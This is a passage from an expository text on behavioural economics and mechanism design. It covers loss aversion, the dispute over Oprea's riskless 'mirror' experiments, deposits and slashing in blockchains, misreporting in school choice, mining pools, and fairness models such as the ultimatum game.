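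Some critics think the usual experimental design produces loss aversion. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (2015), Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart offered people even-chance gambles to accept or reject. When the possible gains ran up to twice the possible losses, as in many earlier experiments, people looked loss-averse. The effect vanished when gains and losses covered the same range, and reversed when losses covered the wider range. Walasek and Stewart suggest that people judge an amount partly by how it ranks among the others they have seen. If so, λ depends on the set of gambles as well as the person. David Gal and Derek Rucker go further in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), arguing that losses do not generally have more impact than gains. The meta-analysis makes that claim hard to accept for gambles over money. It is weaker evidence against Walasek and Stewart's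 explanation, because separate studies differ in many ways at once, while their experiment changed only the range.

The way a protocol groups decisions also affects how much risk people take. Suppose someone counts each lost dollar as 2.25 dollars and otherwise judges a bet by its average outcome. They refuse an even chance of gaining $200 or losing $100, because 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 225 is −12.5. If they consider two such bets together, they face a 25% chance of gaining $400, a 50% chance of gaining $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. They accept, because the total is now +37.5. Economists call the tendency to refuse bets because they are considered one at a time *myopic loss aversion*. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) varied separately how often investors saw results and how often they could change their decisions. Only the frequency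 of decisions mattered. A protocol that asks people to commit for a year may therefore attract more risk-taking than one that asks every week, even if both send weekly reports.

### Lotteries without risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked whether these patterns have much to do with risk. He described sets of 100 boxes to 184 people online. One set had $25 in 90 boxes and nothing in the other 10. As a lottery, it paid the contents of one box chosen at random. As a *mirror*, it paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Each person valued 12 such sets under both payment rules, using price lists with real money at stake.

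A mirror involves no uncertainty, so nobody who understands one has a reason to value it at anything other than its average. Participants nevertheless undervalued the mirror worth $22.50 and overvalued the one worth $2.50. Overall, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries.

Oprea also measured loss aversion, putting −$10 in half the boxes and a positive sum in the rest. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong in mirrors, which pay the average of all the boxes, as in lotteries, where the estimates of λ ran from 1.5 to nearly 2. With $14 in the positive boxes, a mirror pays a certain $2, so anyone who refuses it gives up $2.

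People who showed the patterns more strongly in mirrors also tended to show them more strongly in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. 82% showed the patterns in mirrors, and only 14% showed them in lotteries alone. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes people make because it is hard to combine many amounts into one value. He argued that they are weak evidence of people's tastes and that policymakers should not accommodate them.

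### The dispute over confusion

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025, and Simonsohn summarised the results on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Before the task, participants had to answer comprehension questions about what lotteries and mirrors paid, with as many attempts as they needed, and 75% made at least one error. Among the 25% who made none, the median person valued mirrors at their average and lotteries much as prospect theory predicts.

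Simonsohn also counted people who gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. In Oprea's data 21% gave such answers, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even Oprea's participants who made no comprehension errors did worse than the participants in every earlier study Simonsohn examined.

Confused answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who pays no attention and picks a point near the middle of a scale from $0 to $25 will value both a 10% chance and a 90% chance of $25 at about $12.50, though the average payoffs are $2.50 and $22.50. For losses, the same habit makes the person seem too worried about small risks and not worried enough about large ones, so the whole fourfold pattern appears without any attitude to risk. The habit also produces a correlation between mirrors and lotteries, because the same people are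 inattentive in both tasks. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, adds this point in a revised summary of the critique.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea objected to the use of medians. Suppose a third of people value the $2.50 mirror at $12.50 and the rest value it correctly. The median is $2.50, but the mean is $5.83. Among participants without comprehension errors, the mean valuation of mirrors still differed from the true value in every task, in the direction prospect theory predicts for lotteries, and the correlation between mirror and lottery valuations stayed about as strong. Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, answered that the mean describes almost none of these participants, since only 3% of them gave a value near it for the $2.50 mirror.

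Oprea's better argument rests on the comprehension questions, which he wrote to teach participants. Errors on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Only 12% of all errors were both on the last question and consistent with people mistaking mirrors for lotteries. He reads the errors as a sign of low effort, because people who made more of them showed stronger patterns in lotteries as well as in mirrors.

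He also points out that about three-quarters of the deviations went in the direction prospect theory predicts. That is weak evidence, because random answers would show the same pattern. On a scale from $0 to $25, nine in ten random answers are too high when the correct one is $2.50, and three in four are too high when it is $6.25.

Oprea and Simonsohn both think that people who don't work through a problem give answers resembling prospect theory. Oprea calls this a response to complexity, and Simonsohn calls it measurement error. They disagree about how often this happened in earlier studies, and the sixfold difference in incoherent answers favours Simonsohn.

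Most new experiments count against the mirror results, but not all. George Wu asked people for simple choices, such as $2.50 for certain or a 10% chance of $25, because random answers to these push results towards an even split and so cannot create the pattern. With lotteries, people gambled more on unlikely gains than on likely ones, but with mirrors they gambled equally often on both. However, Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which simple choices between mirrors closely matched those between lotteries. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that the method used to elicit values for mirrors fails a test of behavioural incentive compatibility. In that test, 55% of people valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25, and those who passed gave values much closer to the true averages.

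Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that mirrors can produce the patterns but rejects Oprea's inference. Kahneman and Tversky never presented the patterns as rational, and wrote that departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also did not confine the patterns to risk, since they derived the value function from how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, where changes also matter more than levels. Wakker argues that finding the same patterns without risk supports prospect theory, and that complexity helps explain the patterns instead of replacing them.

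In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea agrees in part, saying that his article does not reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour. The theory therefore remains useful for prediction. It is still unclear whether people would stand by these choices on reflection.

### New evidence in 2026

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran several experiments with more than 4,000 people in total. They tested the common ratio effect, the pattern in Kahneman and Tversky's original pair of choices, and the tendency to refuse small gambles with a good average return. They did not test the fourfold pattern.

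Participants chose between bags of coloured tickets. In the risky tasks, tickets of different colours paid different amounts. In the riskless tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but participants had to work out that amount from a formula such as 0.8 × $30. Before each choice, some participants filled in a table showing what each ticket paid and how likely it was.

In the risky tasks with one certain option, these participants chose that option 74% of the time, while someone who cared only about the average payoff would have chosen it half the time. People who filled in the table correctly were slightly more cautious than those who made errors (75% against 67%) and showed a larger common ratio effect (15 percentage points against 8). In the riskless tasks, both patterns shrank sharply when the tables made people think about each option, and they survived mainly among people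 who had mistaken the task for a risky one. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that finding a pattern in riskless tasks does not reliably show that the risky choices are mistakes.

Bernheim and colleagues also asked people why they lacked confidence in their choices. For half of the risky choices, the main reason was that the person couldn't know what they would receive. Bernheim and colleagues treat this as a fact about gambling, not as doubt about the decision. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the survey with a follow-up question. Of the people who gave this reason, 74% said the uncertain result had made it hard to know which option was best for them. Enke and Graeber suggest that people who show these patterns are neither making a mistake nor expressing an unusual taste, but lack information about their own best choice. For example, someone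 offered a 75% chance of $80 may play safe because they don't know exactly what it is worth to them.

Complexity can distort choices even if it doesn't push people toward a particular option. Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, built an index of how hard it is to choose between two lotteries and applied it to a million decisions. Harder choices were much noisier. In the exponential formula for imperfect choice, this corresponds to a lower μ, the sensitivity to payoffs. Suppose a person who cares only about average payoffs chooses between a lottery worth $20 on average and a certain $18. They take the lottery 88% of the time at μ = 1 but only 62% of the time at μ = 0.25, so they seem risk-averse. If the certain amount is $22, the same fall in μ makes them take the lottery 38% of the time instead of 12%, so they seem risk-seeking. Letting noise depend on complexity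 added one parameter and improved the fit to the data by 14%, a larger improvement than all the parts of prospect theory gave together.

Some recent theories assume that people dislike complexity. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) measures how far a lottery is from a certain payment, based on the chances and how different the outcomes seem. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) counts complexity itself as a drawback, so splitting one prize into several nearly equal ones can change the lottery's value. If these theories are right, simplifying a payment makes it more valuable even to someone who already understands it. Enke and Shubatt's data are evidence against this, since they found far more noise in people's choices than dislike of complexity.

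### Explaining a risk or removing it

Suppose a protocol takes a $100 deposit from each participant, and honest participants lose it through bad luck 1% of the time. The risk costs each of them $1 on average, but under the 1992 estimates they would pay up to $2.55 to avoid it, so someone who would otherwise gain $2 from taking part will stay away.

If the extra $1.55 comes from a mistake, the designer can bring this person in by explaining that the risk costs $1 on average. If it comes from a preference, the designer has to insure participants against bad luck or do without them. Oprea's original conclusion would favour explaining the risk. Later evidence suggests that an explanation alone will leave much of the $1.55 in place, because the people who understood their choices best still valued lotteries much as prospect theory predicts.

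A public protocol will also attract people like the 75% who made comprehension errors. Their answers may be a poor guide to their preferences, but the designer still has to predict what they will do. How a question is asked may affect their choices more than the risk does. When Oprea switched from price lists to the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, valuations changed about four times as much as when he removed the risk from the lotteries, and loss aversion weakened.

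A pilot in the protocol's own format is therefore a better guide than a published λ. The designer could show half the volunteers only the 1% chance of losing $100, show the other half the average loss of $1 too, and ask everyone what they would pay for insurance. If the median is $2.55 in the first group and about $1.20 in the second, most of the amount above $1 in the first group was probably a mistake. Some volunteers may just repeat the number on the screen, so the designer should also check whether those who see the average are more likely to take part with their own money.

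## Incentive guarantees when participants are averse to losses

A protocol that takes deposits and imposes penalties can be worth joining on average and still look like a bad deal to a loss-averse person. Whether honest people join, and what they do after a fault, then depends on quantities that the usual incentive proofs leave out, such as the loss-aversion coefficient λ.

### Deposits that honest people refuse

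Suppose a protocol takes a deposit of 16 from each participant and pays 1 a month for honest work. In 1% of months an honest participant suffers a fault, such as a computer crash, and loses the deposit instead of earning the reward. The average gain is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 16 = 0.83 a month, so a standard analysis predicts that honest people will join.

Under the 1992 prospect theory formulas, a 99% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.912, and a 1% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.040. A gain of 1 has a value of 1, and a loss of 16 has a value of −11.47λ. The prospect is therefore worth about 0.91 − 0.455λ.

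| λ | Source of the estimate | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.820 | Lower end of the range in the 2024 meta-analysis | +0.08 |
| 1.955 | Average in the meta-analysis | +0.02 |
| 2.102 | Upper end of the range | −0.05 |
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate | −0.11 |

The value changes sign when λ is almost exactly 2, which is within the meta-analysis's range for the average person. The calculation is rough because the studies behind the 1.955 figure used different assumptions about the other parameters. Since λ varies between people, a designer needs to know how many potential participants have a λ above 2, which can't be worked out from an average.

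Loss aversion alone would not make people refuse to participate. Someone who multiplied losses by 2.25 but otherwise used the stated figures would value the monthly prospect at 0.99 − 0.36 = +0.63. People refuse because they also treat the 1% chance of a fault as if it were nearly 4%, and the two effects multiply.

The designer can bring in a person with λ = 2.25 by either raising the reward to 1.15 or cutting the penalty to 14. A cheaper method is to settle accounts every two months. The participant then faces a 98% chance of gaining 2, a 2% chance of losing 15 and a tiny chance of losing 32, a prospect worth +0.05 under the formulas. This works only if people judge the two months together, as in the earlier example of paired bets.

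### Hiding a fault

Suppose a participant has already had a fault. Admitting it costs 8 for certain. Hiding it carries a 50% chance of discovery, which costs 16. Both choices cost 8 on average, so a risk-neutral participant has no reason to prefer either.

Under the 1992 formulas, admitting the fault is worth −14.0 and hiding it −11.7, so the participant hides it. A different λ would not change the choice, because both options are losses. To get the participant to admit the fault, the operator would have to raise the chance of discovery to about 64% or cut the penalty for admitting it to less than 6.5.

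Changing how the operator presents the penalty might also work. Suppose the operator freezes the full 16 after any suspicious event and returns 8 to anyone who explains what happened. A participant who regards the frozen money as gone compares a certain gain of 8 with an even chance of recovering 16. Under the formulas, these are worth 6.2 and 4.8, so the participant admits the fault, although the final amounts are the same as before. But people may not write off a frozen deposit so quickly, and someone who still counts it as theirs will keep hiding the fault.

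### Slashing in proof-of-stake blockchains

Some blockchains, which are shared transaction records that many computers maintain, rely on deposits of this kind. In a *proof-of-stake* blockchain, *validators* lock up coins as a stake and earn rewards for checking transactions and adding them to the record in batches called blocks. *Slashing* destroys part or all of the stake of a validator that breaks the rules, for example by signing two conflicting blocks.

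Slashing makes validators more expensive to bribe. Following the payoff table in *STAKESURE* (2024), suppose a validator has a stake of 16, honest work earns 1, and an attacker pays bribes in advance. If the attack fails, an honest validator ends up with 17. Without slashing, a corrupt one ends up with 16 plus the bribe, so any bribe above 1 is tempting. With slashing, a corrupt validator is left with only the bribe, which must therefore exceed 17. This protection depends on validators expecting the attack to fail, because after a successful attack nobody slashes the attackers. (Attacks in which validators coordinate raise further problems.)

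Loss aversion makes penalties a stronger deterrent. A risk-neutral validator facing an even chance of losing 16 would want a possible gain of more than 16 in return. Under the 1992 estimates, a loss-averse validator would want about 44. *Reward Mechanism for Blockchains Using Evolutionary Game Theory* (2021) uses loss aversion to justify penalties much larger than the rewards. But it also cites evidence that people are more willing to be dishonest to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which gives reason to expect validators to hide their faults.

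The same caution keeps honest people from joining. Analyses of blockchain security often leave out the decision to join. *CoBRA* (2025), which designs a way to confirm transactions when some validators are rational, assumes that rewards exceed costs and that validators have already decided taking part is worthwhile. That is reasonable for studying what validators do after joining, but the cost of an attack also depends on how many join.

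Suppose 300 people with equal stakes consider becoming validators on the terms of the deposit example. Half have a λ of 1.5 and half have a λ of 2.5. An attacker needs to corrupt a third of the validators, each of whom sees an even chance of losing the stake. The less loss-averse half would each want a bribe of about 28. If all 300 joined, the attacker would bribe 100 people from that half for a total of about 2,800. But joining has a value of −0.23 to the more loss-averse half, so they stay away, and the attacker needs only 50 bribes, for a total of about 1,400. The attack costs half as much without them, even though the attacker would not have bribed them.

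*Incentives Don't Solve Blockchain's Problems* (Ketsdever and Fischer, 2019) makes a similar objection to rules that punish every validator who builds on the wrong version of the record. Such rules punish the unlucky along with the dishonest, so they discourage risk-averse users and leave more influence to adversaries who accept risk. An adversary could also feed honest validators a false version of the record to get them punished.

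Oderbolz, Marosvölgyi and Hafner (2024), in *Towards an Optimal Staking Design*, looked for the effect in weekly data on six blockchains from 2022 and 2023. Ethereum, Solana, Polkadot and Cosmos could destroy a validator's stake, while Avalanche and Cardano could only reduce rewards. The share of coins staked tended to grow more slowly, or shrink faster, where validators could lose their stake. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary. It covers only six blockchains, which also differ in many other ways. Even a firm result would not show loss aversion, since a risk-neutral person also dislikes losing a stake by accident.

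A designer can reduce the conflict by punishing likely accidents less than likely attacks. If the penalty for an honest fault were 2 instead of 16, joining would be worth +0.75 to a person with λ = 2.25, and the penalty for signing conflicting blocks could stay at 16. But the protocol must be able to distinguish accidents from attacks. Oderbolz and colleagues point out that validators can attack by agreeing to go offline, and from outside this looks like broken machines.

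### Leaving the best school off the list

Loss aversion can also undermine a strategy-proof protocol that involves no money. Under *expectation-based loss aversion*, a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, people's reference point is what they expect to happen. A student who applies to a popular school starts to hope for a place, so a rejection feels like a loss, which the student can avoid by not applying.

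Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, applied this theory to ranked lists. Suppose a student values an elite school more than a district school, by an amount v. The district school is certain to accept the student, and the elite school would accept them with probability p. If the student ranks the elite school first, the possible feelings are as follows.

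- With probability p the student gets in. Compared with the 1 − p chance of the district school that they had expected, this feels like a gain worth η(1 − p)v, where η is the weight on feelings of gain and loss.
- With probability 1 − p the student is disappointed. Compared with the p chance of the elite school, this feels like a loss worth ηλpv.

Adding the average benefit of the school itself, pv, gives a total of

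pv − Λp(1 − p)v, where Λ = η(λ − 1).

Leaving the elite school off the list gives 0, so applying is worthwhile only if 1 − Λ(1 − p) is at least 0, which means that p is at least 1 − 1/Λ. With Λ = 1.5, the cutoff is one third. If the elite school is worth 100 more than the district school, a student with a 20% chance gets 20 − 24 = −4 from applying and leaves it off. A student with a 50% chance gets 50 − 37.5 = +12.5 and applies. The first student leaves the school off deliberately, understanding that applying can't harm their chance of a place at the district school.

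When Λ is 1 or less, truthful ranking is always best. Meisner and von Wangenheim set η to 1, so Λ equals λ − 1. They note that about 38% of the estimates in an earlier version of the meta-analysis have λ above 2. With η set to 1, the average person, whose λ is 1.955, would always rank truthfully, but a sizeable minority would not.

Estimates from gambles are a poor guide to Λ, however. If a student with Λ = 1.5 judged a coin toss by the formula above, they would refuse to risk $100 for any prize under $700, which is extremely cautious. But the theory allows people to judge a quick coin toss against the money they already have. In that case the student would take the same bet for any prize above $175, which is slightly less cautious than average.

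With more schools, a student with Λ = 1.5 certainly ranks truthfully if the chance at their favourite is above one third, and certainly doesn't if it is below one sixth. In between, the answer depends on the other schools. (This excludes cases such as a boys' school and a girls' school, where being eligible for one rules out the other.)

The misreports can also hurt other students. Suppose two students compete for one elite place, and each knows only their own score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The higher score wins. With Λ = 1.5, a student whose score is below one third doesn't apply. One time in nine both scores are that low, so the place stays empty. If students differ in Λ, a student with a lower score may take a place that a more loss-averse student would have won by applying.

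Students' beliefs also affect the lists they submit, although strategy-proofness was supposed to make those beliefs irrelevant. A student who expects discrimination, rightly or wrongly, may not apply to a school that would have accepted them, and a planner who reads the lists as true preferences will conclude that such students don't want to go there. Overconfidence, by contrast, makes people more truthful. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, a post on the 190 Research Blog, describes an experiment in which correcting the overconfidence of lower-ranked students often led to more untruthful lists.

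### Disappointment or mistake

The usual explanation for untruthful lists is that people don't see that truthful ranking is best. If so, explaining the protocol better should help. If students are avoiding disappointment, this won't help, and the designer has to reduce their uncertainty. For example, if students pick in turn, as in a serial dictatorship, each knows what they will get when they choose. Meisner and von Wangenheim prove that where loss aversion makes deferred acceptance fail, no other protocol that asks for preferences once, without feedback, can guarantee the same allocation.

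Li's comparison of picking in turn with submitting lists can't separate the two explanations, because picking in turn both makes the best choice obvious and removes the uncertainty.

The lists themselves are more informative, because loss aversion can justify only certain misreports. Schools the student prefers to the one they rank first must appear in reverse order of preference, and all the others in their true order. If a student's true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the theory allows the list 2, 1, 3, 4 but never 1, 3, 2, 4. Anyone who avoids risk by putting 3 above 2 would gain even more by putting 3 above 1.

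Of the 23 possible untruthful orders of four prizes, 7 (30%) fit this pattern. In Li's data, 29% of the lists were untruthful, and 57% of those fit the pattern. This is well above chance but leaves over 40% of the misreports unexplained. Some of the fitting lists may also be mistakes. For instance, a complete reversal of the true order fits the theory, but a person who thought the last position was the best one would also submit it. Low-priority participants misreported more often, as the theory predicts, but people who wrongly believe that an ambitious first choice wastes a turn would also misreport more when their chances are poor.

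Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin, in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, also reanalysed existing data and concluded that some people may deliberately avoid small chances of good outcomes. Chen, Katuščák and colleagues (2025) tested the role of disappointment directly in *Does disappointment aversion explain non-truthful reporting in strategy-proof mechanisms?* They reduced the match to a simple choice with two possible outcomes, which removed most other reasons for misreporting, and varied whether disappointment could affect the choice. They found only a small effect, which they argue is roughly an upper limit for more complicated matches because disappointment was most likely to affect choices in their design.

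The direct test deserves more weight than the reanalyses, which fit Λ to lists that people had already submitted. Loss aversion is probably a minor cause of misreporting in laboratories. But people may be much less disappointed over a few dollars than over a school, so the laboratory result may not apply to real admissions.

People may also dislike rejection itself. In *Report-Dependent Utility and Strategy-Proofness* (2022), Meisner models participants who enjoy getting what they ranked highly, and *Rankings-Dependent Preferences* (2023) studies a similar idea in an experiment with real goods. A school that is certain to reject the student would distinguish this from expectation-based loss aversion. A loss-averse student has no hope to lose when p = 0, so they don't care whether the school is on the list. A student who dislikes rejection would strictly prefer to leave it off, because listing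 it turns the district school from a first choice into a second.

### Block rewards and mining pools

Risk also causes problems in *proof-of-work* blockchains such as Bitcoin, where *miners* race to solve a computational puzzle. The first to solve it adds the next block and receives the whole reward. A miner with 1% of the computing power wins about 1% of the time.

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) asked what makes a good rule for turning each miner's computing power into a chance of winning the reward. A good rule treats all miners alike and never pays out more than the reward. It also gives miners no reason to split into several fake accounts, or to merge and share the reward in proportion to their computing power. If miners care only about their average reward, Bitcoin's rule has all these properties, and it is the only such rule that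 always pays out the whole reward.

If miners are risk-averse, the only rule with all these properties is one that never pays anybody. If a miner with some chance of winning splits into two equal miners, each wins with probability q by symmetry. Splitting must not be profitable, so the original miner's chance was at least 2q. If the two halves then merge again and share the reward equally, each one's expected utility goes from q × U(1), where U(1) is the utility of the whole reward, to at least 2q × U(½). For a risk-averse person, half the reward has more than half the utility of the whole, so both gain by merging. With a square-root utility function, for example, each goes from q to at least 1.41q.

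Miners do merge into *mining pools* that share their rewards. According to Ketsdever and Fischer, six pools did over 80% of Bitcoin mining in June 2018. This concentration matters because anyone who controls most of the computing power can control the record. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden regard pools as strong evidence that miners are risk-averse. The theorem implies that a different rule for awarding the whole prize would not remove the incentive to form pools.

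Prospect theory makes a less straightforward prediction, because people overweight small chances. Suppose two miners each have a 1% chance of the whole reward. If they pool, each has a 2% chance of half the reward. Under the 1992 estimates, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.055 and a 2% chance has a weight of 0.081. Half the reward has 0.54 times the value of the whole, so pooling is worth 0.044 to each miner, compared with 0.055 for mining alone. Two small miners who considered only the prize would therefore stay separate.

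But miners also pay for electricity whether or not they find a block. Suppose a block pays 100, a miner has a 20% chance of finding one each month, and running costs are 15 a month. Mining alone gives a 20% chance of gaining 85 and an 80% chance of losing 15, which the formulas value at −3.3. A large pool that pays a steady 20 a month gives a certain gain of 5 after costs, valued at +4.1. On this account, miners join pools to avoid repeated monthly losses, even if they would also buy lottery tickets.

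Albrecher, Fouque and Goffard (2025), in *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools*, estimate that a miner who spent €800,000 on 800 machines would find about 0.22 blocks a month on average, so about four months in five would bring nothing. (At French electricity prices the miner would lose money either way.) In the *pay-per-share* pools they study, the manager pays miners for each solution to an easier version of the puzzle, whether or not the pool finds a block. The manager takes on the risk and charges a higher fee for it.

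Albrecher and colleagues also list benefits of pools that have nothing to do with risk, such as data storage and faster connections. Some miners pay to join pools that don't share rewards. The popularity of pools is therefore weaker evidence of risk aversion than Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden suggest, though it is hard to see why miners would pay extra for pay-per-share if they didn't mind risk.

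The theorem covers only rules that give the whole reward to one miner. If the protocol divides each reward in exact proportion to computing power, miners face no uncertainty, so risk aversion has no effect. The protocol can estimate each miner's power by counting solutions to an easier puzzle, as pools do. With 1,000 easy solutions for each block, a miner with 1% of the power would find 10 on average, give or take 3, and receive roughly 1% of every reward. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden compare this to the revelation principle, since the protocol does for the miners what they would otherwise arrange among themselves. Their sketch of this scheme leaves out some incentive problems, such as miners who delay publishing their solutions.

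### Why the revelation principle fails

The revelation principle depends on expected utility. Phade and Anantharam (2021) show this in *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* with an example in which an operator can give a participant one of three things.

- A is an even chance of 4.60 or nothing.
- B is an even chance of 3.30 or 1.
- C is 1.99 for certain.

These numbers are the values Rosa places on the outcomes. She gives an even chance a weight of 0.435, so A is worth 0.435 × 4.60 = 2.00 to her and B is worth 1 + 0.435 × 2.30 = 2.00. Both are worth slightly more to her than C.

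The operator wants people like Rosa, who are indifferent between A and B, to get A or B with equal probability, and people who want only C to get C. One protocol that works is to let everyone choose, since Rosa can toss a coin to decide between A and B.

According to the revelation principle, the operator could instead ask for Rosa's type and toss the coin for her. But if she reports truthfully, she faces four equally likely results, 4.60, 3.30, 1 and 0. Her weights for a 75%, 50% and 25% chance are 0.585, 0.435 and 0.308, so this mixture is worth 0.585 × 1 + 0.435 × 2.30 + 0.308 × 1.30 = 1.985 to her. C is worth 1.99, so she lies about her type to get it. This could not happen under expected utility, because a mixture of two options each worth 2 is also worth 2.

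Phade and Anantharam restore the principle by having the operator toss the coin before asking anything. In their *mediated* protocols, the operator first sends each participant a message, such as "a truthful report from your type will bring A". Rosa then compares 2.00 with 1.99 and reports truthfully, whether the message names A or B. Phade and Anantharam prove that truthful mediated protocols can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any ordinary protocol. When truthfulness is an equilibrium that depends on what others do, the messages may have to be private, because a participant's honesty can depend on not knowing what the operator told the others. For dominant strategies, a public message is enough.

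The example also shows a weakness in the ordinary notion of a dominant strategy. Suppose Rosa gets A or B if she tells the truth, depending on another participant's report, and always gets C if she lies. Telling the truth is better for her whichever report the other participant makes. But if she thinks the two reports are equally likely, she values telling the truth at 1.985 and lying at 1.99. Second-price auctions avoid this problem for bidders who know the item's value and have a fixed reference point, because each possible rival bid leads to a sure payoff rather than another gamble.

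A designer with some spare money can often ignore the problem. Honesty fails here by only 0.005, and making C worth 1.98 would restore it. The problem is more serious for impossibility proofs that rely on the principle, like the one for the piano trade. With participants like Rosa, such a proof must also rule out truthful mediated protocols.

### Designing from observed choices

All these models require a formula for what participants value. In 2014 the economist Geoffroy de Clippel proposed a theory of design that does not. As Hayashi, Jain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Behavioral strong implementation*, it starts from the options each person would choose from each possible set. These choices need not be consistent with any ranking.

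In a *behavioural equilibrium*, de Clippel's version of Nash equilibrium, each person would choose the actual outcome from all the outcomes they could bring about by changing only their own strategy. For rational people, the two definitions are equivalent.

One of de Clippel's examples concerns willpower. Suppose three flatmates want to save money, but a restaurant, a holiday and a new television tempt them all, and each can resist only one temptation at a time. If one of them chose for the group from all four options, they would give in. A protocol can instead make saving the default and let each flatmate replace it with just one of the temptations, a different one for each person. Each then chooses between saving and a single temptation, and resists. (A complete design must also make sure that giving in isn't another equilibrium.)

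No ranking of the options can describe these people's choices. A flatmate might choose the restaurant from all four options but would reject it when the only alternative is saving. A rational person who picks an option from a large set also picks it from any smaller set that contains it.

Hayashi and colleagues prove that if the flatmates can make agreements, the solution fails and no other protocol can secure the shared goal. Together the flatmates control all three temptations, and none of them can resist all three.

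The same method could apply to the participant who hides a fault. A designer who observed that people hide it when the penalty for owning up is 8, but own up when it is 6, could set the penalty at 6 without estimating λ or asking whether the choice was a mistake. However, the method can require a lot of data. With 10 possible outcomes there are 1,013 sets of two or more options, and since the choices need not follow any pattern, observing some of them may reveal little about the rest. The theory also assumes that participants know how the others would choose in each situation, and it does not settle which goal the designer should pursue when people's choices contradict each other.

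## Social preferences: fairness, reciprocity and honesty

The loss-averse participants described so far still care only about their own payoffs. *Social preferences* are concerns for other people's payoffs, for fairness, or for how others have behaved. They include a dislike of unequal outcomes, a wish to raise the total that everyone receives, and reciprocity, which means answering kindness with kindness and harm with harm. Many people are also reluctant to lie. None of these motives involves an error in reasoning. Several of them can lead to the same action, so experimenters look for games that separate them.

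### Refusing an unequal split

In the *ultimatum game*, which Werner Güth and two colleagues first ran in Germany in 1982, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. Both get their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who knows this offers the smallest one possible.

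Real proposers offer far more. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, collected 875 offers from nine experiments, including Güth's. Proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the money in 71% of cases, and less than 20% in fewer than 4%. Responders often refuse low offers. *Does Laboratory Trading Mirror Behavior in Real World Markets?* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2011) reports that responders refused 26.4% of all offers in an experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. A responder who refuses an offer of 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to stop the proposer from getting 8.

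Refusal rates in Roth's experiment were higher in the United States and Slovenia than in Japan and Israel. Differences between small-scale societies are larger. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 of them, average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. In parts of Papua New Guinea, people refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

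### The Fehr–Schmidt model

Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 that some people dislike inequality, and dislike it most when they are the ones behind. If a person receives x and the other person receives y, the first person's utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

α measures how much a person dislikes having less than the other, and β how much they dislike having more. These parameters are unrelated to the exponents in prospect theory. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. They regard this last condition as loss aversion, with an equal split as the reference point. In larger groups, the model averages each person's comparisons over everyone else.

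If the proposer offers s out of 10, the responder gets a utility of s − α(10 − 2s) from accepting and 0 from refusing. Accepting is better when s is above 10α/(1 + 2α). With α = 1, the responder refuses anything below 3.33. For instance, if the offer is 3, the proposer would keep 7, and accepting would be worth 3 − 4 = −1 to the responder.

Fehr and Schmidt chose a mix of α values that roughly matched behaviour in ultimatum games. The last column below shows what a proposer would earn on average by offering a random responder the minimum each group would accept.

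| α | Assumed share of people | Smallest acceptable offer | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Anything above 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.50 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.33 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 10% | 4.44 | 5.6 |

A proposer who cares only about money should therefore offer 3.33, so a fairly generous offer is weak evidence of a generous proposer. The *dictator game* removes the fear of refusal by letting one person divide the money without the other's consent. In one experiment, about 20% of people gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. The formula predicts only the two extremes, because someone with β above 0.5 gains from every unit given until the shares are equal, while someone with a lower β loses from every unit given. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that the dislike of being ahead grows more than proportionally with the gap, which would explain the intermediate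 gifts.

### Raising the total

A dislike of inequality and a concern for total welfare lead to different choices when raising the total also increases inequality. In one choice from a 2002 study by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, a person could give themselves and a stranger 400 units each, or keep 400 and give the stranger 750. The second option cost the chooser nothing, and 69% took it. When it cost the chooser 25 units, about half still took it.

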